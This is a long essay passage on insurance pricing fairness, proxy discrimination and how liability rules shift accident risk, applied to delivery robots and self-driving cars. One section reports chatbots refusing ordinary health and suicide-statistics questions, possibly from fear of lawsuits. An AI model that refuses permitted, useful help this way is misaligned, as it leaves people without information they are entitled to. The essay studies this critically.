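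*Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) traces how actuaries' idea of fairness has changed. Its author, the sociologist Laurence Barry, read a century of proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. Insurance was originally based on the assumption that nobody could know an individual's risk, so members of a group shared their losses. Over the 20th century, actuaries increasingly considered a premium fair if it correctly measured each person's risk. Barry argues that big data has pushed this further, basing fairness on correct computation instead of solidarity.

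Actuarially accurate premiums can still perpetuate past injustice. Many American insurers use credit scores to set premiums because the scores predict claims. At public hearings, insurers said this is because people with good credit are more careful. Representatives of the public replied that the scores predict who will file a claim after an accident, not who will have one. If two equally good drivers each dent a car, one might pay $600 for the repair from savings while the other, who has no savings, files a claim. Charging the second driver a higher premium would be actuarially accurate, even though both are equally dangerous on the road. Actuarial accuracy depends on what the insurer pays, which can differ from how much harm people cause or suffer.

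### Court rulings on men and women

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension for life costs more to provide for a woman. Hardy's talk for actuaries, *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2023), gives the example of Tom and Jane, who have identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each. Tom's money buys $6,500 a month for life, while Jane's buys $5,000. An actuary can defend both figures because Jane will probably collect for longer. Courts have rejected that defense twice in the United States and once in the European Union.

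In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department paid retired men and women equal pensions but made women contribute almost 15 percent more from their wages. The US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. The Court accepted that women as a group live longer, but the law protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had paid extra for years of pension they would not live to collect. The Court added that insurance always involves some people subsidizing others, and that employers don't usually charge fit and unfit workers different amounts.

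In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona offered its employees a pension plan that paid women less per month than men who had contributed the same amount. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, stood to receive about $320 a month, while a man with the same savings would have received $354. Arizona pointed out that every insurer in its plan used separate mortality tables for men and women. The Court held that the state was responsible for the plan it had offered, so the insurers' practices did not excuse the unequal benefits.

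Both rulings had limited effects on prices. Los Angeles had already equalized contributions in 1975 because of a new California law, and the Supreme Court refused to order refunds. In *Norris*, the Court required equal treatment only for contributions made after the ruling took effect. Employers' plans moved to tables that combine the sexes, but Title VII doesn't apply to insurance that people buy for themselves. Pantin notes that insurers can generally still charge men and women different prices for life and car insurance. A man whose plan let him withdraw his savings could therefore still buy a larger pension elsewhere.

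A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex mattered to the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court didn't find that the statistics were wrong. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had gone further, comparing sex with race as something a person cannot influence.

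Since then, insurers in the EU have had to quote men and women the same price for new policies if everything else about them is the same, which it rarely is. Men in Britain still paid more for car insurance on average, but that proves little by itself because they tend to drive farther and in more powerful cars. However, Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, found signs that insurers had begun to use young drivers' occupations as a proxy for sex, by charging more for jobs that mostly men do.

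### Taking a proxy out of a price

An occupation used this way is a proxy, a permitted variable that stands in for a forbidden one. Insurers can use a proxy without meaning to. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens and proposes a formula to prevent it.

An invented country has two equally large regions, North and South, and two groups, A and B. The law lets insurers price by region but not by group.

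| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents in group A | 80% | 20% |
| Share of residents in group B | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss, group A | 100 | 120 |
| Expected loss, group B | 200 | 220 |
| **Price that ignores group** | **120** | **200** |
| **Discrimination-free price** | **150** | **170** |

An insurer that ignores group charges each region its average loss. In the North that is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, and in the South it is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 220 = 200. Southerners pay 80 more, but moving a person of either group from North to South raises the expected loss by only 20. The other 60 arises because a larger share of Southerners belong to group B, so region acts as a proxy for group.

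In symbols, the price that ignores group is

price(*x*) = Σ loss(*x*, *d*) × share of group *d* among people with characteristic *x*

where *x* is the region and the sum runs over the groups. Lindholm and colleagues replace the local share with one set of weights for everyone:

price(*x*) = Σ loss(*x*, *d*) × weight of group *d*

Each group makes up half the country, so the natural weights are one half each. The North pays (100 + 200) / 2 = 150 and the South pays (120 + 220) / 2 = 170. The difference is now 20, which is the effect of place alone.

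The discrimination-free prices are less accurate. They differ from a customer's own expected loss by 50 on average, compared with 32 when the insurer ignored group. Group A customers in the North, whose expected loss is 100, now pay 150 instead of 120, so they have more reason to leave. A rival that still ignored group could undercut the insurer there, so the method is hard to sustain unless every insurer has to use it.

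Total premium income stays the same in this example because living in the South adds the same amount to both groups' losses, but it can change in other cases. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, women make up 85 percent of smokers and 30 percent of nonsmokers, and they make more claims than men. The formula lowers the price for smokers and raises it slightly for nonsmokers, but the premiums then cover only 110.77 of every 112 claims. Giving women a weight of 48.3 percent, instead of their actual share of 44.8 percent, makes the premiums cover all the claims.

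An insurer can't use the formula without knowing each customer's group. If the insurer in the example had never recorded customers' groups, it would see average losses of 120 and 200 but couldn't tell that 60 of the difference came from the mix of residents. A law that forbids insurers to collect data on race can therefore make this kind of discrimination harder to remove. Customers may reasonably not want to tell an insurer their ethnicity. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to group data that has been altered to protect privacy.

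The formula also leaves some inequality in place. Group B still pays 166 on average and group A pays 154, because more of group B lives in the South. If the South has more fires because the city closed its fire stations, residents still pay higher premiums as a result. Lindholm and colleagues say their method doesn't try to correct historical injustice. Their *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that a price free of proxy discrimination can fail three popular tests of fairness between groups, one of which requires every group to have the same distribution of prices.

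Charging everyone 160 would pass that test, but the average error would rise from 50 to 56. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove a general result of this kind. Regulators can require an insurer's price classes to have similar mixes of groups, but past a certain threshold, making the mixes more similar must move premiums further from individual risk. Mathematics can show how much accuracy is lost at each step, but how much loss to accept is a judgment for society.

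### What an accurate liability premium passes on

In the cases so far, the person who pays the premium has also been the person whose risk the insurer measures. With liability insurance, a robot fleet's operator pays the premium, but pedestrians bear the danger. Actuarial fairness applies to the operator's premium, not to how much danger the fleet may create or for whom.

An accurate liability premium equals the fleet's expected liability, so it reflects any inequality in damages or in rates of claiming. On the two streets described earlier, an insurer with perfect data would charge $4.8 million for each expected death on Street A and $1 million for each on Street B, without any error, proxy or prejudice. If it charged the same rate for both streets, a fleet that worked mainly on Street B could rightly complain that its premium was actuarially unfair.

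Better data would not solve this problem and could make it worse. An insurer that knows only a fleet's total mileage charges the same for a mile on either street, so the premium gives the fleet no reason to favor one. Pricing each street separately is fairer to the fleet, but it also lets the fleet save money by slowing down on Street A and speeding up on Street B, which would put people on Street B in more danger.

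### Whether the principle could justify less protection for a poorer pedestrian

Anyone who thinks people should pay for the risks they create should want the fleet to pay more on Street B. If a death does $10 million of harm and the insurer expects to pay $1 million, the victims and their families bear the other $9 million, which subsidizes the fleet. The fleet could object that its customers shouldn't have to subsidize precautions on Street B that cost more than they save, but that saving leaves out the harm the insurer doesn't pay for.

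The worry about customers leaving applies to fleets, which might abandon an insurer that charged more than expected liability, but not to pedestrians, who never joined the pool and can't leave it. The risk of losing fleets is a reason to apply the same rules to every insurer, but it doesn't justify accepting more injuries on one street. The argument that prices reward care also weakens the fleet's case, because an accurate premium rewards care on Street B only to the extent that the care reduces payouts, and payouts there are low.

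A pedestrian's own behavior is a better basis for different treatment than poverty, because running into traffic adds to the risk and being poor does not. But suppose people on Street B cross mid-block more often because the city never built a crosswalk. Robots would then hit more of them at any given speed. An accurate premium would rise with the number of injuries, which would be a reason to slow the robots down.

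Pantin's argument does not help the fleet either, because it is about how participants in a voluntary arrangement should share its gains. A pedestrian is not a participant and gains nothing from the policy except the chance of compensation.

Consent is the most serious possible justification for the unequal treatment. In *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) argue that a fair premium is whatever the parties agree to when both are equally uncertain about the event. The residents of Street B might conceivably accept faster robots in return for money, but the fleet should have to make them an offer, and they should be free to refuse it. A price agreed between the fleet and its insurer can't replace the residents' consent. Even if both companies were equally uncertain about accidents, their agreement would show only that the premium was fair between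 them.

Daniels's objection is stronger here than it was for health insurance. A healthy applicant who wants a lower premium hopes to profit from their own trait, while a fleet that speeds up on Street B profits from someone else's low wages. I can't find a version of actuarial fairness that permits this. The oldest version Barry and Charpentier mention is a Kansas regulator's 1909 rule that insurers should treat similar people in the same way. If we extend it from customers to pedestrians, it suggests that two people who are equally likely to be hit, and would be equally badly hurt, should get the same protection.

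Actuarial fairness could justify both a smaller premium and a smaller payout when a poorer person insures against losing wages, since there is less income to replace. Neither the lower premium nor the lower payout makes it acceptable to expose that person to a higher chance of losing a leg.

An insurer could try to correct the problem by applying the formula from Lindholm and colleagues to victims instead of customers. Suppose the figures for North and South were an insurer's expected payouts, in thousands of dollars, for a robot injury to a resident of each group. At an accurate premium, the fleet's operator would pay $120,000 for each expected injury in the North and $200,000 in the South. Equal weights would change those prices to $150,000 and $170,000, so the operator would have less incentive to take less care in the North.

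But a $20,000 difference would remain, and if the injuries are equally severe, it is no more acceptable than the rest. The insurer would also need to know which group each past victim belonged to, and its records would omit everyone who never made a claim. A rival could offer a cheaper policy to fleets that work mainly in the North, and a fleet large enough to go without insurance would again face costs of $120,000 and $200,000. Only changing what a fleet owes after an injury would affect its incentives whether or not it buys insurance.

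## Choosing a liability rule by how it shifts risk

Lawmakers have often changed what people and companies owe after an accident, and economists have compared deaths before and after these changes. These studies rarely concern AI, but they show whether people take less care when they owe less for the harm they cause, and sometimes who gets hurt as a result.

### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

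Between 1971 and 1976, sixteen American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages, whoever caused the crash. An injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. Some states define a serious injury by a minimum medical bill, and others by a description of the injury.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, points out that no-fault insurance laws limited claims for injuries but left drivers liable for damaged vehicles. A driver who bruised someone's ribs and crushed their bumper might owe only for the bumper. These laws are therefore one of the closest real tests of what happens when liability falls for injuries but not for property damage.

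The Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault* summarizes the economist Elisabeth Landes's comparison of fatal accident rates across the fifty states from 1967 to 1976. Fatal accidents rose by about 4 percent in states that barred lawsuits over injuries with less than $500 in medical bills, and by more than 10 percent where the threshold was $1,500. States with very low thresholds showed no clear increase. Landes estimated that these limits on lawsuits had led to between 376 and 1,009 extra fatal accidents.

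Another team reran Landes's analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two other studies found no significant effect. RAND researchers who studied 1967 to 1989 found no evidence that fatal accident rates had risen in the sixteen states, and no link between no-fault insurance and careless driving.

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss concluded that no-fault car insurance raised death rates by 5.5 to 9.9 percent, in a version of their study described by Knowledge at Wharton that starts in 1982. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001) used data from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states chose no-fault because of their accident records. A simple comparison of states doesn't isolate the effect of no-fault. Between 1982 and 1994, the fatal accident rate was about 15 percent lower in no-fault states than elsewhere, but drivers in the other states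 also sped more, drank more and drove more miles on dangerous rural roads, and emergency care there was worse.

Most states also made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so earlier studies had mixed up the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They found that limits on lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6 percent, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year nationwide. When they looked only at the four-year window around each law, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

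The better-controlled studies mostly point to a modest rise in deaths under no-fault, though there are too many null results to ignore. Families can still sue over a death, so deaths probably rose because habits such as tailgating cause both minor injuries and deaths. A robot company that shortens its vehicles' following distances because minor injuries now cost it less would probably kill more people too.

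Drivers also risk dying in a crash, which gives them a reason to be careful that a company running empty delivery robots lacks. Financial incentives might therefore matter more for such a company than they did for drivers.

No-fault didn't save money. A RAND review that Insurance Journal covered in 2010 found that injury costs in no-fault states were 12 percent higher than in other states in 1987 and 73 percent higher by 2004, mainly because medical claims had grown.

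### Limits on damages and accidental deaths

Since the 1980s many states have also limited damages, which supporters call tort reform. The standard theory, which Viscusi sets out in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, predicts that these limits make products more dangerous.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, then both at Emory University, argued that lower liability costs can also prevent deaths, because companies can charge less for medicines, safety equipment and medical care, and people who buy more of them may live longer. They estimated that the reforms between 1981 and 2000 led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting traffic deaths.

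The figure was 14,222 in an earlier version of the study. Public Citizen, a campaign group that defends the right to sue, called that version "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). The group has a stake in the debate, but an estimate that grows by two thirds between drafts is clearly sensitive to the researchers' methods.

For road accidents, however, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) estimated in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* that the reforms led to about 7,500 more deaths in total. The difference between the totals fits their theory, because reducing what drivers owe after a crash doesn't make medicine cheaper. The results for particular reforms are harder to explain. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths in other accidents and more on the roads. Letting courts reduce damages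 by the amount a victim's own insurance paid was associated with more deaths in other accidents and fewer on the roads.

Shepherd later broke down the non-traffic deaths by age and sex. Women, children and older people benefited less from the reforms than others did, and some reforms were associated with higher death rates in these groups. Caps on damages for pain and suffering also reduced their awards the most. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies took less care around people whose injuries now cost them less in damages.

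This evidence is still indirect, because state death rates don't show what any company did, and toddlers and construction workers die in different kinds of accidents. But the breakdown shows why a regulator shouldn't judge a liability rule by total deaths alone, since a reform could save lives overall and still shift risk toward children.

### Employers and oil producers

Workers' compensation is also a no-fault scheme, yet it seems to have made work safer. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated that American job deaths would be at least a fifth higher without it. It differs from no-fault car insurance in who pays. A large employer's premiums rise when its workers get hurt, so the employer loses money after each injury even though nobody sues. Under no-fault car insurance, much of the cost of a minor injury moves from the driver who caused it to the victim's insurer.

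However, Price Fishback found that coal mining deaths rose when states first replaced negligence lawsuits with workers' compensation. Miners worked in separate underground rooms where managers could rarely watch them, and their pay depended on how much coal they dug. Mine owners may have found it cheaper to compensate families than to supervise every room, and miners who knew their families would be compensated had less reason to slow down. Charging for each injury works best when the payer can prevent injuries, and a company can control its own robots far more easily than a mine owner could control hundreds of miners.

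Neither system helps if the payer has no money. In Texas, many small oil and gas producers could once pollute groundwater or abandon a well, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. In the early 2000s, the state began requiring producers to post a bond or similar security. The economist Judson Boomhower compared producers before and after the change and found that small producers' environmental records improved and some of them left the business. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. The rest stopped, but that oil had cost society more to extract than it was worth.

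Cohen and Dehejia's results for drivers seem to contradict this. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 percent, because newly insured drivers were less careful. A bond creates a different incentive because the company that issued it can demand its money back from the oil producer after paying a claim, and can refuse a producer with a bad record. A car insurer normally bears the loss itself. A rule that makes AI companies prove they can pay should therefore leave them with something to lose.

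### When refusing to help is cheaper

Liability can also make people withhold something useful. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 questions a year about chest pain. If it answers them, it persuades 20 people who would otherwise have died to call an ambulance, and wrongly reassures 2 people, who die. If the families of those two can each recover $1 million, answering costs the company $2 million a year. Refusing costs nothing, because American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so the families of the other 20 would have no claim. A company that earned less than $2 million a year from the answers would save money by refusing, and 18 more people would die each year.

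California's electric utilities are a clear example of defensive action. When a power line starts a fire, courts there can make the utility pay for damaged property even if the utility was careful. Families of people who die in the fire usually have to prove negligence, so it is easier to recover damages for a house than for a death.

In November 2018, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started a fire that killed 85 people. Two months later, PG&E filed for bankruptcy, facing an estimated $30 billion in claims from this and earlier fires. In October 2019, as strong winds approached, it cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, including about 30,000 customers registered in a program for people with medical needs. Some of them needed electricity to run breathing machines or keep medicine cold. One man who used oxygen died minutes after his power went off. His family blamed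 the shutoff, but the autopsy found that he had died of heart disease.

The shutoffs probably prevented some fires, since inspectors found more than a hundred places where wind had damaged the equipment. PG&E had other reasons for caution, including a criminal investigation and a regulator that had approved the practice. But a fire could bankrupt the company, while customers bore most of the harm from an outage. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that customers could not sue over the 2019 shutoffs by arguing that poor maintenance had made them necessary. The state regulator did penalize PG&E $106 million for handling the shutoffs badly, which gave the company some reason to warn people properly.

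Doctors take defensive action as well. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that in the 1980s, hospital care for older heart patients cost 5 to 9 percent less in states that directly limited malpractice liability, without noticeably worse results. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a similar effect in American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. Inpatient spending on those patients was about 5 percent lower, and their health didn't measurably suffer.

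In these studies, doctors reacted to liability by doing too much, but other doctors react by avoiding patients. In a 2003 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 42 percent of Pennsylvania specialists in fields with frequent lawsuits said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by dropping risky procedures or turning away patients with complicated problems. The doctors were describing themselves during a political fight over insurance costs, so they may have exaggerated. If their answers were accurate, the people who lost care were often the sickest.

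For chatbots, the evidence is mixed. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025, after families had sued it, but regulators were also pressing the company, and the restriction may have protected children. In a study published in August 2025, RAND researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Google's Gemini often declined to answer directly, even when asked for basic statistics. That makes it less useful to a student or a worried parent, but the study couldn't show whether Google feared lawsuits, bad publicity or harm to users.

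Other evidence points the opposite way. Stanford researchers found that 26 percent of chatbot answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but less than 1 percent did in 2025. Companies that compete for users have a strong reason to make their chatbots helpful, and for ordinary health questions that reason seems to have outweighed any fear of lawsuits. Researchers could test whether lawsuits cause refusals by asking a company's chatbot the same questions before and after a court ruling, then comparing any change with the change in chatbots that the ruling doesn't affect.

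### Negligence, strict liability and funds for AI

Under negligence, the company in the chest-pain example would owe nothing if its answers met a reasonable standard, even though two people died. Negligence is therefore less likely than strict liability to discourage a service that mostly helps strangers. That advantage largely disappears for a delivery robot, which endangers pedestrians without benefiting them.

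Courts have much less to work out under strict liability. Shavell doubts that judges could determine whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how long a manufacturer should test a new material. They don't need to under this rule, because the company saves money by finding every worthwhile precaution itself, including ones that no court has heard of. But the company will look hardest for precautions that protect the people whose claims would cost it the most.

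The choice of liability rule should also take into account how other people respond to the AI system. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. If 10 percent of cars drive themselves and cars meet at random, 81 percent of encounters are between two human drivers, 18 percent involve one car of each type, and 1 percent involve two self-driving cars. In simulations, human drivers can become less careful when they believe the other car will avoid them. The researchers favor comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to each side's fault, so everyone keeps some reason to be careful.

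Their results come from a mathematical model. Comparative negligence also has a drawback for pedestrians. If Street B has no crosswalk, courts may often blame the people who cross there, which gives the robot company less reason to slow down, as in Casey's example of the teenagers.

Some commentators would replace most lawsuits over self-driving cars with a no-fault fund. They cite the federal program for people injured by vaccines, which pays victims from a tax on each dose. One supporter calculated that a tax of less than $1,000 per car would be enough. *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* (Johnson, 2021) objects that supporters have exaggerated the threat lawsuits pose to the industry, and that a fund could weaken the incentive to make cars safe. The $243 million verdict against Tesla, an early test of the first objection, did not threaten the company's survival.

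The strength of Johnson's second objection depends on how the fund raises its money. If every manufacturer pays $1,000 per car, a company whose cars injure a hundred people pays the same rate as one whose cars injure nobody. A fund could instead charge each company for the injuries its own cars cause, as workers' compensation does with large employers. A fund could also pay people who would never have found a lawyer, which would make it better than ordinary lawsuits for a retired pedestrian on Street B if the fund learned about the injury.

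The table compares these rules and others explained later in this section. It shows whether each rule removes the three main reasons why harming some people costs a payer less than harming others.

| Rule | Lower awards for some victims | Victims who don't claim | Payers who can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Strict liability | Remain | Fewer, because proof is easier | Remain |
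| No-fault fund with a flat fee | Irrelevant, since no injury costs the company more | Same | Victims are safe, incentives are not |
| No-fault fund that charges for each injury | Depends on the charge | Mostly solved | Remain, unless the company pays in advance |
| Required assets or bond | Remain | Remain | Solved up to the required amount |
| Blended damages tables | Smaller gaps, mainly for children | Remain | Remain |
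| Flat awards | Solved for the harms they cover | Remain | Remain |
| Damages paid to the state | Depends on how the state values harm | Solved if the state learns of the accident | Remain |

### Shavell's proposal to pay damages to the state

Shavell's proposal addresses a weakness of strict liability that appears when two self-driving cars hit each other. Suppose Anna and Ben each lose $25,000 in a crash, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, which leaves each of them $25,000 worse off, the same as if there were no liability.

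Making the manufacturers liable doesn't help. Anna's manufacturer pays Ben and recovers the money by charging Anna for each mile she travels, while Ben's manufacturer compensates Anna for her own loss. She still bears only $25,000, now through the mileage charge. Liability does put pressure on manufacturers, but it removes the pressure that would otherwise come from buyers who worry about their own losses.

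In the model, a traveler gets a benefit *b(y)* from *y* miles of travel and spends *x* on the car's safety. The traveler's expected accident loss is

*L* = *kyŷq(x, x̂)h*

Here *ŷ* and *x̂* are the miles and safety that everyone else chooses, *kyŷ* is the expected number of close encounters with other cars, *q* is the chance that an encounter becomes a crash, and *h* is the harm to each side. Without liability, or with ordinary strict liability, the traveler chooses *x* and *y* to maximize *b(y)* − *x* − *L*. But every crash also harms the other side by *h*, so the best choice for society maximizes *b(y)* − *x* − 2*L*. The traveler ignores half the harm and therefore buys too little safety and travels too much, given what everyone else does.

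Shavell proposes that each side pay the state an amount equal to the other side's loss. Anna then bears her own $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000, so she faces the full cost of the crash. The result is the same if her manufacturer owes the payment and passes it on through the mileage charge. The table adapts one of Shavell's examples, in which someone who travels 10,000 miles chooses between two cars.

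| | Less safe car | Safer car |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $31,000 |
| Traveler's own expected losses | $3,750 | $3,125 |
| Expected losses to others | $3,750 | $3,125 |
| **Traveler's bill under ordinary strict liability** | **$33,750** | $34,125 |
| **Traveler's bill if damages go to the state** | $37,500 | **$37,250** |

The safer car costs $1,000 more and prevents $1,250 of losses, but the traveler gets only half of that $1,250 unless damages go to the state. A negligence rule could also lead manufacturers to build the safer car, if courts knew the right standard. But people would still travel too much, for the same reason that a company with careful robots runs too many of them.

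Victims would get no damages under this proposal. Shavell argues that their own insurance can cover them more cheaply than lawsuits do. That works for people with good health and disability insurance, but a cleaner with neither would lose her only chance of compensation for a broken leg. The state could use some of the money to pay her, but reliably covering everyone's full losses would bring back the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

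Both sides would also want to hide a crash. In the example, Anna and Ben would save $50,000 between them by not reporting it. Shavell expects self-driving cars to record their crashes electronically and would require the systems to report them. He hesitates to recommend the rule for other accidents because people can hide them more easily.

The case for paying damages to the state is even weaker when a robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, so ordinary strict liability can already make the company pay the full cost. Shavell acknowledges that existing rules may work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. Sending the pedestrian's damages to the state would take away her compensation and add little to the company's incentive to prevent harm.

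Pedestrians could benefit from a rule that separates what a company pays from what a victim receives. The state could charge a company for killing a retired widower even if no relative has a claim. This would fix the problem of victims who can't or don't claim, but not the problem of unequal awards. If the state valued each death by the person's lost earnings, the company would still pay less for a death on Street B.

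### Equal awards on the two streets

Damages tables that combine data for everyone are the most limited way to make awards more equal. For the four children whose lost earnings ranged from about $1.07 million to $2.12 million, a simple average would give each child $1.45 million. The payer would have no financial reason to treat them differently, but injuring the white boy would cost about $660,000 less. A court could avoid that reduction by using the highest figure for every child, which would make companies more careful around all of them but cost more.

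A flat award pays the same for every death. The fund that Congress created for victims of the September 11 attacks combined flat amounts with compensation for each victim's lost earnings, so the families of bankers received far more than the families of dishwashers. The flat amounts were $250,000 per death for pain and suffering and $100,000 for each spouse or dependent. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later concluded that every family should have received the same amount.

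The families of high earners could reasonably object that a flat award wouldn't replace what they had lost. Separating what the company pays from what families receive answers much of this objection. A company could pay $6 million for every death into a fund, and the fund could pay families according to their losses.

On the two streets described earlier, slowing down costs the delivery fleet $0.30 a trip and prevents the same number of deaths on each. The table shows how much slowing down saves the fleet under different rules.

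| What the fleet pays for a death | Saved per trip on Street A | Saved per trip on Street B | Where it slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal awards, only if a claim succeeds | $0.73 | $0.15 | A |
| $6 million, only if a claim succeeds | $0.73 | $0.35 | A and B |
| $2 million for every death | $0.45 | $0.25 | A |
| $6 million for every death | $0.85 | $0.65 | A and B |
| $6 million for every death, but it has only $1 million | $0.35 | $0.15 | A |

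If the fleet pays $6 million for every death, no matter who files the claim, preventing deaths saves it $0.60 a trip on both streets. Preventing scraped cars saves another $0.25 on Street A and $0.05 on Street B. Slowing down therefore saves $0.85 a trip on Street A and $0.65 on Street B, and the fleet slows down on both.

The amount paid per death matters as much as whether it is equal across streets. At $2 million for every death, the fleet pays the same for a death on either street, but it still slows down only on Street A, because the parked cars there cost more to repair. Paying $6 million only for successful claims is barely enough to make the fleet slow down on Street B. If the share of claims that succeed fell from 50 to 40 percent, slowing down there would save $0.29, too little to keep the fleet from speeding up.

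Even with liability set at $6 million per death, the remaining $0.20 difference between the two streets comes entirely from parked cars. If slowing down cost $0.70 a trip instead of $0.30, the fleet would slow down on Street A because of the expensive cars parked there, but drive past the people on Street B at full speed.

Flat awards for deaths also leave awards for other injuries as unequal as before. If compensation for a broken spine still depended on wages, the fleet would have more reason to prevent one on Street A. The fleet would also pay nothing for some harms on either street. An older woman who stops walking to the store because robots rush past her has no claim under any of these rules, and neither does someone who jumps out of the way and is frightened but unhurt.

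The fleet might also respond to a higher charge by leaving Street B, where its deliveries may earn less. That would be defensive action of the kind seen in Pennsylvania, and it would matter most to residents who can't easily go out for food or medicine. A city could require the fleet to serve both streets as a condition of its permit.

The reform can fail if a fleet cannot pay the damages it owes. A fleet with only $1 million to lose saves just $0.15 a trip in expected damages by slowing down on Street B, even if the law sets a much higher award. Slowing down there saves the fleet money overall only if it stands to lose more than $2.5 million for each death. If a faulty software update killed ten people at once, that threshold would rise to $25 million, so lawmakers who set a required amount have to consider both the damages for one death and how many people a single fault could hurt.

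## Setting insurance terms that reduce injuries

Buying insurance is the usual way for a company to show that it can pay for the deaths and injuries it causes. It also gives the insurer a reason to prevent those harms. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. But an insurer loses money only on the harms it has agreed to pay for, so the terms of the policy affect who becomes safer.

### An insurer's tools

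Suppose the delivery fleet that serves the two streets buys liability insurance. A premium based on expected payouts on each street gives the fleet the most reason to protect people whose injuries lead to large payouts. A flat rate per mile gives it no reason to slow down on either street, but does encourage it to drive less, which makes both streets a little safer.

A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, is meant to encourage care, but a fixed deductible does this much better for scrapes than for deaths. With a $10,000 deductible, the fleet pays the whole cost of a scraped car and less than 1 percent of the award for a death. If the premium doesn't depend on speed, slowing down on Street A saves the fleet $0.25 a trip on scrapes and less than a tenth of a cent on deaths, so the deductible mainly protects car owners. The insurer could instead make the fleet pay 20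 percent of every award for a death. That would add almost $0.10 a trip to the savings from slowing down on Street A, enough to make it worthwhile there.

The policy limit caps what the insurer pays, so an insurer with a $1 million limit saves at most $1 million by preventing a death, however much the family loses. A higher limit gives the insurer more reason to inspect the fleet, but it also leaves the fleet's operator with less of its own money at stake. Trout argues that the size of the limit is the main influence on moral hazard.

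An inspection helps the people the inspector is trying to protect. An engineer looking for the causes of expensive claims might spend the day on parking sensors if scraped cars account for most of the cost.

Coverage conditions are more promising for people whose injuries cost insurers little. The insurer can refuse to cover the fleet unless it stays within 6 km/h or passes a test for detecting children, and such a rule applies no matter who is in the road. However, a condition that kept robots out of certain neighborhoods could repeat the pattern of redlining.

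An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, which directly reduces only the insurer's losses. A company rich enough to pay for the excluded harm itself may take more care, but if the company can't pay, the victim bears the loss.

Finally, the insurer handles claims. Investigating why a robot hit someone can protect other pedestrians. Fighting a valid claim saves the insurer money and reduces what future injuries cost the fleet's operator.

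### What fire insurers protected

Fire insurance is a good test of these ideas because fires both destroy property and kill people, and for a long time fire insurers paid only for the property.

After the Great Fire of 1666, London's insurers set up fire brigades to protect the buildings they covered. Fires in uninsured houses could spread to insured ones, so the popular story that crews stood by and let uninsured houses burn is probably exaggerated. In 1833 the main companies combined their brigades. The insurers largely left rescuing people to a charity, the Royal Society for the Protection of Life from Fire, which kept wheeled escape ladders around the city.

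In 1861 a warehouse fire on Tooley Street killed the brigade's chief and destroyed about £2 million of property. The insurers told the government that they would no longer pay to protect the whole city. A public brigade began work in 1866 with a legal duty to protect life as well as property, and took over the charity's ladders in 1867. The insurers then funded a salvage corps to save goods.

American factory insurers did more to prevent fires. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, had an insurer that wouldn't reward him for fire precautions, so in 1835 he founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The factory mutuals inspected their members' mills and later pressed them to install automatic sprinklers. Fire insurers didn't have to pay when a mill worker died, but the sprinklers protected workers as well as looms.

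The Triangle fire in New York shows that protecting workers and protecting property can require different measures. In March 1911 a fire on the upper floors of a garment factory killed 146 workers. The building was fireproof and still stands. Survivors said that a door to the stairs had been locked, apparently to prevent theft. The owners' insurers reportedly paid them about $60,000 more than their documented losses, while the owners later settled lawsuits for $75 a death. Sprinklers, which the factory didn't have, would have protected both the workers and the stock, whereas unlocking the door would have helped only the workers.

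The National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers had founded in 1896, set up a committee on safety to life in 1913. Its work led to a national code for building exits in 1927. New York also passed factory laws, some of which required sprinklers. Public anger probably did more than premiums to cause these changes, but insurers' organizations supplied much of the technical knowledge.

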